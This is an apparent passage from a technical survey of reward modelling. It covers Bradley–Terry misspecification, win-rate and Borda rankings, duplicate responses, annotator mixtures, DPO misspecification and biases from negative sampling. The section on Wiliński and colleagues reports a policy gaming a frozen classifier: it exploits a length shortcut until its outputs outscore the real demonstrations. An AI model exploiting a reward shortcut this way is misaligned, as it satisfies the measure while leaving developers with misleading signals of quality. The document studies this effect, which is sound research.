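The pairwise loss is a constant plus a sum of divergences between the annotators' preference probabilities $\omega$ and the model's predictions, weighted by the comparison distribution $c$. When the Bradley–Terry model fails, no scores can make every divergence zero, so training fits some pairs better at the expense of others. A pair that annotators see ten times as often gets ten times the weight. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that the scores converge to those of the closest Bradley–Terry model (a projection, in statistical terms), with closeness weighted by the comparison distribution.

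Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a more concrete description. For every response $y$, the best scores satisfy

$$\sum_{y'}c(y,y')\,\omega(y,y')=\sum_{y'}c(y,y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

The left side is the share of all comparisons that $y$ wins in the data, and the right side is the share the fitted model predicts. The model therefore matches each response's total wins, even if it gets individual match-ups wrong.

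Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 artificial items whose true scores they knew. They started with preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, then changed who won in ways that kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. They didn't change how often each pair appeared. The condition above allows any change that keeps each item's total wins the same, such as equal numbers of extra wins for A over B, B over C and C over A. They then trained small networks on both the original and the changed preferences.

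| Comparisons | Score error, model holds | Score error, model violated | Error in predicted preferences, model holds | Error in predicted preferences, model violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the scores converged both when the Bradley-Terry model held and when it was violated. But with the largest sample, the predicted preference probabilities were still off by 0.066 on average when the model was violated, compared with 0.028 when it held. More data cannot eliminate the error caused by the violation, so a developer who checks only whether the scores have converged would miss it. The simulation does not show how badly real comparisons violate the model, because the researchers chose the size of the violation.

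### A response that beats every rival but ranks second

The closest model generally depends on which pairs the developer collects, although that simulation kept it fixed by design. Suppose the log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%.

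No scores fit these log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds is a difference of two scores, so the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A, they sum to $\varepsilon+5\varepsilon-\varepsilon=5\varepsilon$.

When the log-odds are small, the closest model is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to them. If the three pairs are equally common and C's score is set to zero, the equations are

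$$2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon,$$

which give $r_A=2.67\varepsilon$ and $r_B=3.33\varepsilon$. B ranks first, although A beats both of the others. If the developer instead collects 45% of comparisons between A and B, 45% between A and C and 10% between B and C, the scores are $1.77\varepsilon$ for A and $1.54\varepsilon$ for B, so A ranks first.

The fit has to spread the $5\varepsilon$ left over from the loop across the three pairs. With equal sampling, each pair's fitted gap is off by a third of it, or $1.67\varepsilon$, which is enough to turn A's lead of $\varepsilon$ over B into a deficit. With the uneven split, errors on the rare B–C pair add little to the loss, so that pair's gap is off by $3.46\varepsilon$ and the other two are off by $0.77\varepsilon$ each. If A meets B and C equally often, B ranks first whenever more than one comparison in seven is between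 B and C.

Solving the exact equations for $\varepsilon=0.4$ gives the same two rankings:

| Pair | Annotators | Fit, equal sampling | Fit, 45/45/10 sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% | 54% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% | 66% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% | 62% |

The equal-sampling case comes from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), where the cause is annotators' limited attention. In that model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference in considered value times an attention multiplier, plus any default tendency, such as favouring the response on the left. Considered value is the judgment annotators would reach after weighing everything relevant. In the example, the considered values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there are no default tendencies. A and C differ the most, but the difference is hard to see, perhaps because C contains a subtle error that few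 annotators check for. The multiplier is $\varepsilon/2$ for that pair and $5\varepsilon$ for B and C, whose difference is obvious.

Xing separates comparisons that are "hard because close", where the options have similar value, from those that are "hard because hidden", where the difference is hard to notice. Annotators split almost evenly in both cases, and a Bradley–Terry model represents the split as a small difference in value. If attention were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the scores. But the model requires the log-odds of preference to sum to zero around a cycle such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, and they generally don't when attention varies between pairs.

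Scores can pass the loop test without measuring considered value. If annotators give every response in a familiar format the same bonus, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the bonus becomes part of the score. Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot separate value, attention and default tendencies. If the defaults can differ from pair to pair, any set of values fits any set of preferences. Even with no defaults, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which of two responses is better.

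Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, violate the Bradley-Terry model. Xing found a larger cyclic component in them than sampling noise could explain. This doesn't establish that limited attention causes the cycles, because pooling voters with different tastes can also produce them.

### Average win rate and the Borda count

B's high score in the equal-sampling case comes from its lopsided victories over C. If every pair is equally common, the condition on total wins becomes

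$$\sum_{y'}\omega(y,y')=\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),$$

where each response also meets itself once and gets half a win. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, the averages are 57% for A, 59% for B and 34% for C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), using a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists. They point out that the result matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

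The argument extends to pairs drawn independently from a response pool $q$. The comparison distribution is then proportional to $q(y)\,q(y')$, and dividing the condition by $q(y)$ shows that the scores rank responses by their win rate against that pool. (A classifier trained to distinguish chosen from rejected responses gives the same order, since its target is the logit of the same win rate.) For example, a pool of 69% A, 15% B and 15% C produces the 45/45/10 split when pairs of identical responses are left out. Against that pool, A wins 53% of the time and B 49%. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, changing the pool can change these win rates but not their order.

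Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they had. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot for students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

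For example, suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.2 units for 80% of users and raises it by 5 units for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 0.84 units, which a model fitted by least squares to numerical utility ratings would recover. But in pairwise comparisons where users always pick the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the time.

Noise in the choices can help the minority here. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry model individually, those who barely care choose almost at random, and the answer that mentions the grant wins 56% of comparisons. Raising the minority's gain from 5 units to 50 would raise the average gain to 9.84 but leave the win rate at 56%, because the minority already choose that answer almost every time.

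Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-response example with equal sampling, people who want A to rank first could vote for C over B. If these votes lowered B's share against C from 88% to below 80%, A would have the highest average win rate, even though no comparison involving A had changed.

They propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged whether a response avoided harm. The predicted distributions were wide where the two aims conflicted. Penalising that spread made the model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The method can reveal disagreement, but a developer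 still has to decide how to resolve it.

### Near-duplicate responses

If scores rank responses by win rate against a pool, duplicating a response can change the ranking. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z, and three types of annotator. Each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities of $\log 100$, $\log 10$ and 0 for its first, second and third choice. The first type, 40% of annotators, ranks the responses X > Y > Z, the second, 30%, ranks them Z > X > Y, and the third, also 30%, ranks them Y > Z > X.

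The group as a whole has cyclic preferences. The table shows how often each response wins, with the totals before and after the developer adds a copy of Z.

| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total | Total with a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy gives every response another opponent identical to Z and raises Z's share of the pool from a third to a half. Y beats Z more often than X does, so Y overtakes X, although nobody's opinion of any response has changed. If X and Y split the rest of the pool equally, Y takes the lead once Z's share passes about 42%. If the group's preferences had fit the Bradley–Terry model, the copy would have had no effect, except a small one from any penalty on large scores.

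Procaccia and colleagues correct for duplicates by weighting responses. They represent each response as a point in a space and give it a weight $w(y)$ equal to the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. A comparison between $y$ and $y'$ then counts in proportion to $w(y)\,w(y')$. If the space is a square and the data contain responses at three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to one of the corners with weight 0.375 gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two corners fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

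They prove that with this weighting, adding a response changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the response is close enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that annotators value similar responses similarly and that every pair has enough data. The weighted scores rank responses by their win rate against a pool with shares $w$. In effect, the method replaces the pool that the developer sampled with one spread evenly over the chosen space.

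Their case study used one request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and also played the annotators:

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Really likes | Mildly interested | Very uninterested |
| Art | Mildly interested | Very uninterested | Really likes |
| Food | Very uninterested | Really likes | Mildly interested |

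These are the tastes from the theoretical example, with romance as X, art as Y and food as Z. Procaccia and colleagues built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they chose each description's topic at random from the three. For the second, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half the descriptions concerned food or restaurants. They trained small networks on numerical representations of the text and averaged the results over 20 runs.

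With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, as the theory predicts. The average rewards barely changed between datasets with the weighted loss. The result also held for a second choice of space, which matters because the first was a high-dimensional cube, much of which may not correspond to any reasonable description of Paris.

The study shows that duplicates can change a reward when each response appears in only one comparison, as is usual for reward models. It doesn't show how often this happens. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary answers to "describe Paris" may not divide so sharply by topic, and that the effect depends on the annotators' tastes.

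### Annotators with different tastes

Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average utilities of every group from these comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose everyone in one group prefers B to A by a utility gap of $\log 2$, and so chooses B two times in three. In a second group, half the annotators prefer B by a gap of $\log 100$ and choose it 99% of the time, while the other half lean towards A and choose B 34% of the time. Overall, the second group also chooses B two times in three, but its average utility gap is 1.98, compared with 0.69 in the first group. More extreme preferences in half of the group can make the average gap arbitrarily large while the overall share choosing B stays the same.

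Dumoulin and colleagues simulated what happens when a reward model treats two annotators as one. On a temperature scale from −10 to 10, one annotator likes iced coffee best at −2.5 and the other likes hot coffee best at 2.5. Each comparison is between two randomly chosen temperatures, and the annotator who likes hot coffee makes 60% of the choices. The model fitted to the combined data puts much of its probability on lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

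The average win rate explains why. If each annotator always picks the coffee closer to their favourite, iced coffee (−2.5) beats a random alternative 70% of the time, lukewarm coffee (0) 75%, and hot coffee (2.5) 80%. Both annotators prefer lukewarm coffee to most other temperatures, so it scores higher than iced coffee and not far below hot coffee. The fitted model didn't have this problem in the previous section, where a single annotator liked both temperatures.

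The experiment was repeated with sentences. One simulated annotator preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens, and the other preferred sentences of 30 to 50. Both judged sentences by their probability under a language model, adjusted for length. After training on 32,768 comparisons split evenly between the two annotators, the policy wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own language model did. When all the comparisons came from one annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the policy learned to write both.

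Averaging the two annotators' reported preferences explains much of this. Together they chose short over medium sentences 60% of the time, medium over long 57% and short over long 53%. Each annotator had strong preferences, but the combined data show only weak ones, and they don't show that each annotator preferred some other length to medium.

Recording who made each choice would help identify the different types of annotator, but pairwise comparisons can sometimes identify them without that information. Procaccia and colleagues note that a mixture of Bradley–Terry annotators can become identifiable when there are enough different responses. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers without knowing who made which choice, although they had to model the mixture explicitly, and the same approach failed on sentences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, says that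 rankings of three or more responses are necessary when annotators are not recorded, which is too strong as a general rule.

### When the policy is too limited for DPO

A projection also occurs when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly but the network cannot represent their utilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the policy's own probabilities determine the reward. It proves that DPO converges to the implicit reward closest to the true one, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The previous section's derivation assumed that the policy could take any form, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

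Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has a single parameter, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{Z}\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big).$$

Raising the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 therefore lowers the probability of response 2 relative to response 3 by the same factor. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards always have the form $(t,-t,0)$, with $t=\beta\theta$. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, matching them requires a positive $t$, because response 1 is better than response 3. Response 2 then gets the lowest implicit reward, even though it is the best of the three.

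If 90% of comparisons are between those two responses and each of the other two pairs makes up 5%, the loss is lowest at $t=0.60$. With $\beta=1$, the policy then writes response 2 with probability 0.16, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.87. With equal numbers of each pair, the loss is lowest at $t=-0.43$. The policy then writes response 2 with probability 0.48, and the average true reward rises from 2 to 2.17. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and neither result involves sampling error.

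Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with fitting a separate reward model first. If that model recovers the true rewards, optimising the same one-parameter policy against it cannot lower the average reward. Their modification, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the implicit reward so that the reward can fit the comparisons without pushing the policy in the wrong direction. In their experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. The one-parameter policy shows how the error arises but gives little idea of how large it is for a language model with billions of parameters.

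### Win rate as the target

One reply to these results is that a reward model should rank by win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only way to evaluate a policy that the preference data themselves justify. They start from two requirements. First, when there is only one prompt, one response and one opponent, the evaluation must increase with the probability that people prefer the response. Second, in all other cases, it must average over prompts, responses and opponents according to how common they are. They prove that only win rates meet both requirements, including versions that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

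On this view, B deserves first place in the three-response example with an even pool because users prefer B to a random response more often than they prefer A to one. The argument also avoids the problem of unobservable utilities, since anyone can measure a win rate by collecting more comparisons.

The choice of increasing function can still change which response ranks higher. Suppose one response beats half its opponents 99% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, while another beats all of them 75% of the time. Their average win rates are 69.5% and 75%, but their average log-odds are 2.09 and 1.10, so the second response ranks higher by win rate and lower by log-odds. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback corresponds to averaging log-odds only if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

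A win rate is also measured against a pool of competing responses. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model the same policy is best against every pool. When the model fails, the scores reflect win rates against the pool that supplied the training pairs. The relevant pool for a developer contains the responses that the new policy will have to beat in use. A company that wants users to prefer its new chatbot to its current one should measure win rates against the current chatbot's answers, on the prompts that users actually send. Old comparisons between other models' answers could produce a different ranking.

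The right opponents can also change during training, because a better policy produces stronger alternatives. Nash learning from human feedback, which Zhang and Ranganath discuss, therefore optimises the opponent as well. In the three-response example, this leads to A, because no mixture of B and C beats A more than half the time.

Developers can sometimes correct for the wrong comparison pool without collecting new comparisons. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a target score first, then estimating each pair's preference probability with any machine-learning model, correcting for how often each pair was selected, and computing the score. The target score then does not depend on how often each pair was compared, provided every pair had some chance of selection and, for a given prompt, selection did not depend on the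 outcome.

The developer still has to choose a score. The next table applies three of the options to the example with $\varepsilon=0.4$. The projection here is the equal-weight least-squares fit to the log-odds. Rank centrality scores each response by the long-run share of time a random walk spends on it, where the walk moves from the current response to each alternative with probability proportional to how often that alternative beats the current one.

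| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 64% | 26% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Rank centrality | 39% | 35% | 26% |

Rank centrality ranks A first, while the other two scores rank B first, even though all three use the same preference probabilities. Frauen and colleagues designed their method for leaderboards, where a fixed set of language models are compared with each other many times. Individual responses usually appear in only one comparison, so applying the method to a reward model would mean relying on a network to predict the outcomes of nearly all the missing comparisons.

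## How the choice of negative samples changes the reward

In approval data and human comparisons, positives and negatives come from the same pool of responses, which annotators sort into approved and disapproved or into winners and losers. Developers often keep the approved responses but take the negatives from an easier source, such as a weaker model, responses to other prompts, or the policy being trained. The pool's distribution then no longer cancels from the density ratio, so the reward partly measures which source a response resembles.

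The approved responses to a prompt still have the distribution $p_+=qa/m$, where $a$ is a response's approval probability and $m$ is the average for the prompt. Write $n$ for the distribution of the negatives, whatever their source. If the developer draws positives and negatives independently, the score converges, up to a prompt constant, to

$$\log\frac{p_+(y)}{n(y)}=\log a(y)+\log\frac{q(y)}{n(y)}-\log m.$$

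Only $\log a$ depends on what annotators think of the response. The term $\log(q/n)$ is high for any response the negative source rarely produces, whether good or bad.

Suppose one sixth of a prompt's pool is short correct answers, one third is long correct answers and half is wrong answers. Annotators approve of correct answers 90% of the time, whatever their length, and of wrong answers 10% of the time. The positives are then 30% short correct, 60% long correct and 10% wrong. If a weaker model supplies negatives that are 20% short correct, 20% long correct and 60% wrong, the density ratios are 1.5, 3 and 0.17, so long correct answers rank first. If a model that writes long answers supplies negatives that are 5% short correct, 60% long correct and 35% wrong, the ratios are 6, 1 and 0.29, so short correct answers rank first. Annotators approve of both kinds of correct answer equally often,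 so the change in ranking comes entirely from the choice of negatives.

| Negatives | Score, up to a prompt constant | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproved responses from the pool | $\text{logit}\,a$ | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Unlabelled responses from the pool | $\log a$ | 0.59 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| Weaker model (20/20/60) | $\log a+\log(q/n)$ | 0.41 | 1.10 | −1.79 |
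| Long-winded model (5/60/35) | $\log a+\log(q/n)$ | 1.79 | 0 | −1.25 |

Matching the two sets on overall length would not solve the problem. If all the wrong answers are short, 60% of both the positives and the long-winded model's negatives are long, yet a correct answer still scores 1.79 lower for being long. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the stricter condition that length has no effect on the reward only if the positives and negatives have the same distribution of lengths among responses with the same content.

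The effect of the source can also outweigh approval. A response that 1% of annotators approve of scores 4.6 lower on $\log a$ than one that all of them approve of. It still ranks higher if its ratio $q/n$ is more than a hundred times the other's, and that ratio has no upper limit.

### Unlabelled responses, weaker models and other prompts

A developer who has only approved responses can use unlabelled responses from the same pool as negatives. Then $n=q$, the source term vanishes, and the score converges to $\log a-\log m$. This score ranks responses by approval even though the negatives include many that annotators would approve of. DDRO learns the same quantity, and both scores compress differences at high approval rates. When approval is as rare as heart emojis were in Han and colleagues' data, messages without one make up nearly the whole pool, so the score is almost the same as the log-odds.

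The rated and unlabelled responses have to come from the same pool. If users rated last year's chatbot and the unlabelled responses come from this year's, the reward again includes the source term, which favours responses typical of last year's chatbot.

When the negative samples come from a weaker model, the reward model gives higher scores to whatever the stronger source writes more often. Some of that is quality, which is why training on such pairs can work, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues. The rest can be length, formatting or favourite phrases. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case, using image captions written by people as positives and a model's captions of the same images as negatives. The resulting reward model agreed with human labels on only 36% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. When choosing among several captions of an image,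 it also picked ones that mentioned more objects that weren't in the image.

Labels from human comparisons can contain the same shortcut if the two responses come from different models. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for generated video, reports that knowing only which two generators made the videos is enough to predict 74.1% to 78.2% of the labels in preference benchmarks. A reward model could therefore do well on such a benchmark by recognising the generator. The study's own model was trained without human preference labels. It scored below a comparable model trained with them on three preference benchmarks, but beat it by 60.1 to 56.3 on VBench-2.0. The study attributes its model's lower scores on the preference benchmarks to this shortcut.

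Responses to other prompts are cheaper still, because the developer only has to shuffle the data. The negatives then follow the average distribution of positives over all prompts, $\bar p_+$, and the score converges to

$$\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{\bar p_+(y)},$$

which is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the response. It measures relevance. Suppose there are 100 equally common topics, every answer stays on its own topic, and 90% of the positives on each topic are accurate. An accurate answer is 100 times as common among the positives for its own topic as among the negatives. So is an inaccurate one, because accuracy is equally common in both sets. Both score $\log 100$, or 4.6.

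Li and colleagues make the same argument for image captions, and they tested it by fine-tuning a model with 2 billion parameters. When the only negatives were captions of other images, the model classified 99% of the training pairs correctly but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. The untrained model scored 56.3% when it judged captions by their likelihood, and a model trained on edited captions scored 58.2%. These differences are small, but the near-perfect training accuracy clearly did not carry over to the benchmark.

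### Edited copies of the positive

A program made some of the edited captions by changing a colour, number or spatial word. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". It made others by shuffling sentences or attaching the end of another caption. A single-word edit leaves the writer, style and length unchanged, so a scorer cannot use these features to tell the two captions apart.

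The positive and negative are no longer independent, because each negative starts from its own positive. The Bradley–Terry model can still hold for the pairs that occur. Let $T(y'\mid y)$ be the probability that the program turns $y$ into $y'$. The pair with $y$ as the original and $y'$ as the edit has probability $p_+(y)\,T(y'\mid y)$, and the reversed pair has probability $p_+(y')\,T(y\mid y')$. If the program makes each edit as often as its reverse, the two $T$ terms cancel, leaving

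$$r(y)-r(y')=\log p_+(y)-\log p_+(y').$$

If 90% of the captions say the fence is red and 10% say it is blue, the score gap between red and blue is $\log 9$, or 2.20. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore learns to prefer the right colour, even though a tenth of the original captions are wrong. Li and colleagues derive the same gap in a simplified model. A program that changed red to blue more often than blue to red would add a bonus for red that the captions don't justify.

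These pairs do not compare unrelated responses. The loss determines the difference in reward between a caption that mentions a red fence and the same caption with a blue fence, but not between either of these and a caption that describes only the horses, because no edit turns one into the other. That difference depends on the network's tendency to give similar text similar scores.

Li and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing every original caption in a batch of eight with every edited caption in the batch, so seven eighths of the comparisons involve different images. For those comparisons, the target is the density ratio between original and edited captions in general. They point out that such a score ranks a model's own captions by how little they resemble edited text and doesn't measure how wrong they are.

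In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) describe a similar limit in robot control. They learn a reward from expert demonstrations and create negatives by adding small random changes to the expert's states and actions. This lowers the reward near the demonstrations, but the network can still overestimate it far from them. They therefore recommend the method for training on fixed data, where the policy is less likely to reach such situations. Edited captions probably have the same weakness, since a policy trained with reinforcement learning can produce mistakes that no editing program makes.

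Even so, the approach produced strong scorers. Li and colleagues froze a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained only a linear scorer on its internal representations, using pairs without human preference labels. The scorer matched the labels on 72.4% of VL-RewardBench pairs, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

The kind of edit still affected what a scorer learned. Li and colleagues ranked the edits by how much they lowered the image–text match according to CLIP, a separate model. They trained one scorer on the quarter that lowered it most and another on the quarter that lowered it least. The two scored similarly on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second scorer did better on the hallucination questions (78.4% versus 72.0%) and worse on the reasoning questions (56.8% versus 63.4%).

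### The current policy as the negative source

In adversarial training, the negatives are the policy's own latest responses. The target is then $\log(p_+/\pi)$, which changes whenever the policy does. In the running example, when the policy starts at 20/20/60, short correct, long correct and wrong answers score 0.41, 1.10 and −1.79. Once it reaches 28/50/22, the scores are 0.07, 0.18 and −0.79, and if it matches the positives exactly, every response scores zero. If it overshoots to 5/90/5, the scores would be 1.79, −0.41 and 0.69. Wrong answers would then outrank long correct ones, because they make up 10% of the positives but only 5% of the policy's output. The score is a correction to one particular policy, so comparing scores from different stages of training means little.

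Refitting the scorer also changes where the policy ends up. Suppose training settles at a policy that is optimal for the reward refitted to it. Putting $r=\log(p_+/\pi)$ into the formula for the optimal policy and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;p_+^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The policy is a compromise between the reference and the positives, and it moves towards the positives as $\beta$ shrinks. A frozen scorer behaves quite differently. The table gives the final shares of short correct, long correct and wrong answers when the policy starts at 20/20/60, which is also the reference:

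| $\beta$ | Frozen scorer | Refitted scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% / 60% / 10% | 29% / 41% / 29% |
| 0.1 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 30% / 57% / 12% |

With a light penalty, the policy trained on the frozen scorer ends up writing only long answers, while the one trained on the refitted scorer stops near the positive samples. With a heavy penalty, refitting leaves many more wrong answers than keeping the scorer frozen, because the reward shrinks before the policy has finished improving.

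Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran this comparison on a language model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the main demonstrations, which were 4,000 answers addressed to either adults or children. For each audience, the researchers trained a logistic classifier to distinguish these answers from the responses of a 3-billion-parameter policy. Each classifier used only eight features of a response: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, five topic proportions, and length.

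The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. If the density ratio in feature space is $\rho$, the ideal reward is $\log(\rho/(1+\rho))$. This never exceeds zero, so increasing an already large ratio adds little reward. Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 adds 0.60, but going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.09.

Wiliński and colleagues found that a classifier fitted once to the initial responses rewarded length for both audiences. When they froze it and trained the policy against it, average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. On held-out prompts, demonstrations outscored policy responses only 7.6% of the time, so the classifier usually rated the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations. When they refitted the classifier regularly, average length stayed near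 648 tokens and demonstrations outscored policy responses about 54% of the time.

Refitting the classifier also improved the answers, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge preferred the policy trained with refitting over the original model 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained with the frozen classifier. When the researchers removed length from the features, the two schedules did almost equally well, at 84.6% and 83.7%, so the frozen classifier's poor result came mostly from the length shortcut.

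### Discriminator rewards and pairwise training

Wiliński and colleagues also trained with DPO on the same kind of data, using demonstrations as the chosen responses and saved policy responses as the rejected ones. They note that pairwise training and classification target the same log density ratio here. However, DPO uses the full text and a fixed set of rejected responses, while the classifier takes eight numbers as input and is refitted during training with negatives from the updated policy.

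The table gives win rates against the original model, excluding ties. Direct optimisation uses the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, without fitting a classifier.

| Training starts from | DPO | Direct optimisation | Classifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 46.9% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| A model fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 82.0% | 73.8% | 85.8% |

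Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%, so the classifier reward did better than fine-tuning only when it was added afterwards. Its lead over DPO in that setting is modest, and the 95% intervals overlap. With a Gemma policy that had already been fine-tuned, however, direct optimisation reached 75.9% and the classifier reward 61.8%.

A classifier that separates two sources well may still be poor at choosing between responses from one of them. In a separate test, a demonstration outscored a policy response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when Wiliński and colleagues used the same classifiers to choose the best of 16 responses from one model, the chosen response beat a random alternative only 54% of the time for adults and 63% for children. They attribute this to a lack of variety among the candidates. The density ratio suggests another reason, which is that a feature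 shared by all of a model's responses helps separate them from demonstrations but doesn't help rank them.

Classifier accuracy is also a poor guide to progress during training. In early versions of *TAD*, the robotics method mentioned in the introduction, the classifier distinguished the teacher's behaviour from the student's with 99.8% accuracy, yet the student succeeded at its task 25.4% of the time, about the same as before training. Weakening the classifier's training lowered its accuracy to 70–80% but did not improve the student. After changes to the classifier's inputs, the student's learning rate and other settings, the student in the best version succeeded 76.6% of the time.

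Falling classifier accuracy is equally ambiguous, since it could mean that the policy has caught up with the demonstrations or that the classifier has become worse at distinguishing the policy's outputs from them. For this reason, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats accuracy near 50% as a good sign only if the policy's own success rate is rising.

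A developer can avoid the source term by labelling the policy's own responses. If a program checks each response and the developer pairs correct responses with incorrect ones, both sets come from the same pool and the target is again the log-odds of passing the check. Li and colleagues retrained their scorer on 3,462 pairs of this kind and used it to choose among 16 captions. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell by 5.1 percentage points compared with the model's default output, an improvement that the scorers trained on edited captions had not achieved. However, the scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 66.9% to 61.5%. The result also doesn't show that the captions were better overall, because the same check supplied the labels and measured the outcome.

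### POLAR: a reward for resembling a reference

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also train a scorer, POLAR, to recognise the source of a response, but for a large collection of language models at once. POLAR takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response. In the first stage of training, the positive candidate comes from the same model as the reference, and the negative candidate comes from a different one. This stage uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss and no human judgements.

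Dou and colleagues motivate this with the formula for the optimal policy, in which the reward is a log ratio between a target policy and the initial policy. The negatives in the first stage come from randomly chosen models, however, so the estimand is slightly different. If the collection is large, the score for a candidate $y$ given a reference $y_0$ converges, up to a constant, to approximately

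$$\log\frac{\sum_k P(k\mid y_0)\,\pi_k(y)}{\bar\pi(y)},$$

where $P(k\mid y_0)$ is the probability that model $k$ wrote the reference and $\bar\pi$ is the average over the collection. It measures how much likelier the candidate becomes once we know that the same model wrote the reference.

Suppose half the models write long answers 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time. If the reference is long, there is an 80% chance that it came from the first half, so another answer from the same model would be long 68% of the time, compared with 50% across all models. A long candidate therefore scores $\log(0.68/0.50) \approx 0.31$, and a short one scores $\log(0.32/0.50) \approx -0.45$. The two scores swap if the reference is short, and in both cases they don't depend on whether long answers are better.

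A second stage adds human judgment. People rank three responses to a prompt, the best becomes the reference, and the scorer learns to prefer the second-best to the worst. During reinforcement learning, POLAR scores each response by its similarity to a good reference answer.

The version with 7 billion parameters reached 81.0% agreement with human rankings on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model tested. When Dou and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, Llama's average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3. The best result with an existing reward model was 49.6.

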